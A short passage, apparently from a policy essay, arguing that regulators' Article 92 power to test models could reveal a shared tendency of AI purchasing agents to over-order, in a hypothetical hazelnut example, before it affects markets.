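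For some questions, the power to test models may be more useful than the power to request records. Article 92 covers access to the model and doesn't mention customers' traffic, but experts could use that access to run the frost-report experiment on models from several providers. If every model tended to over-order, the experts would discover this shared tendency before any firm's agent bought hazelnuts. To estimate how much the firms would buy, the experts would still need to know how many firms had put such agents in charge of purchasing.
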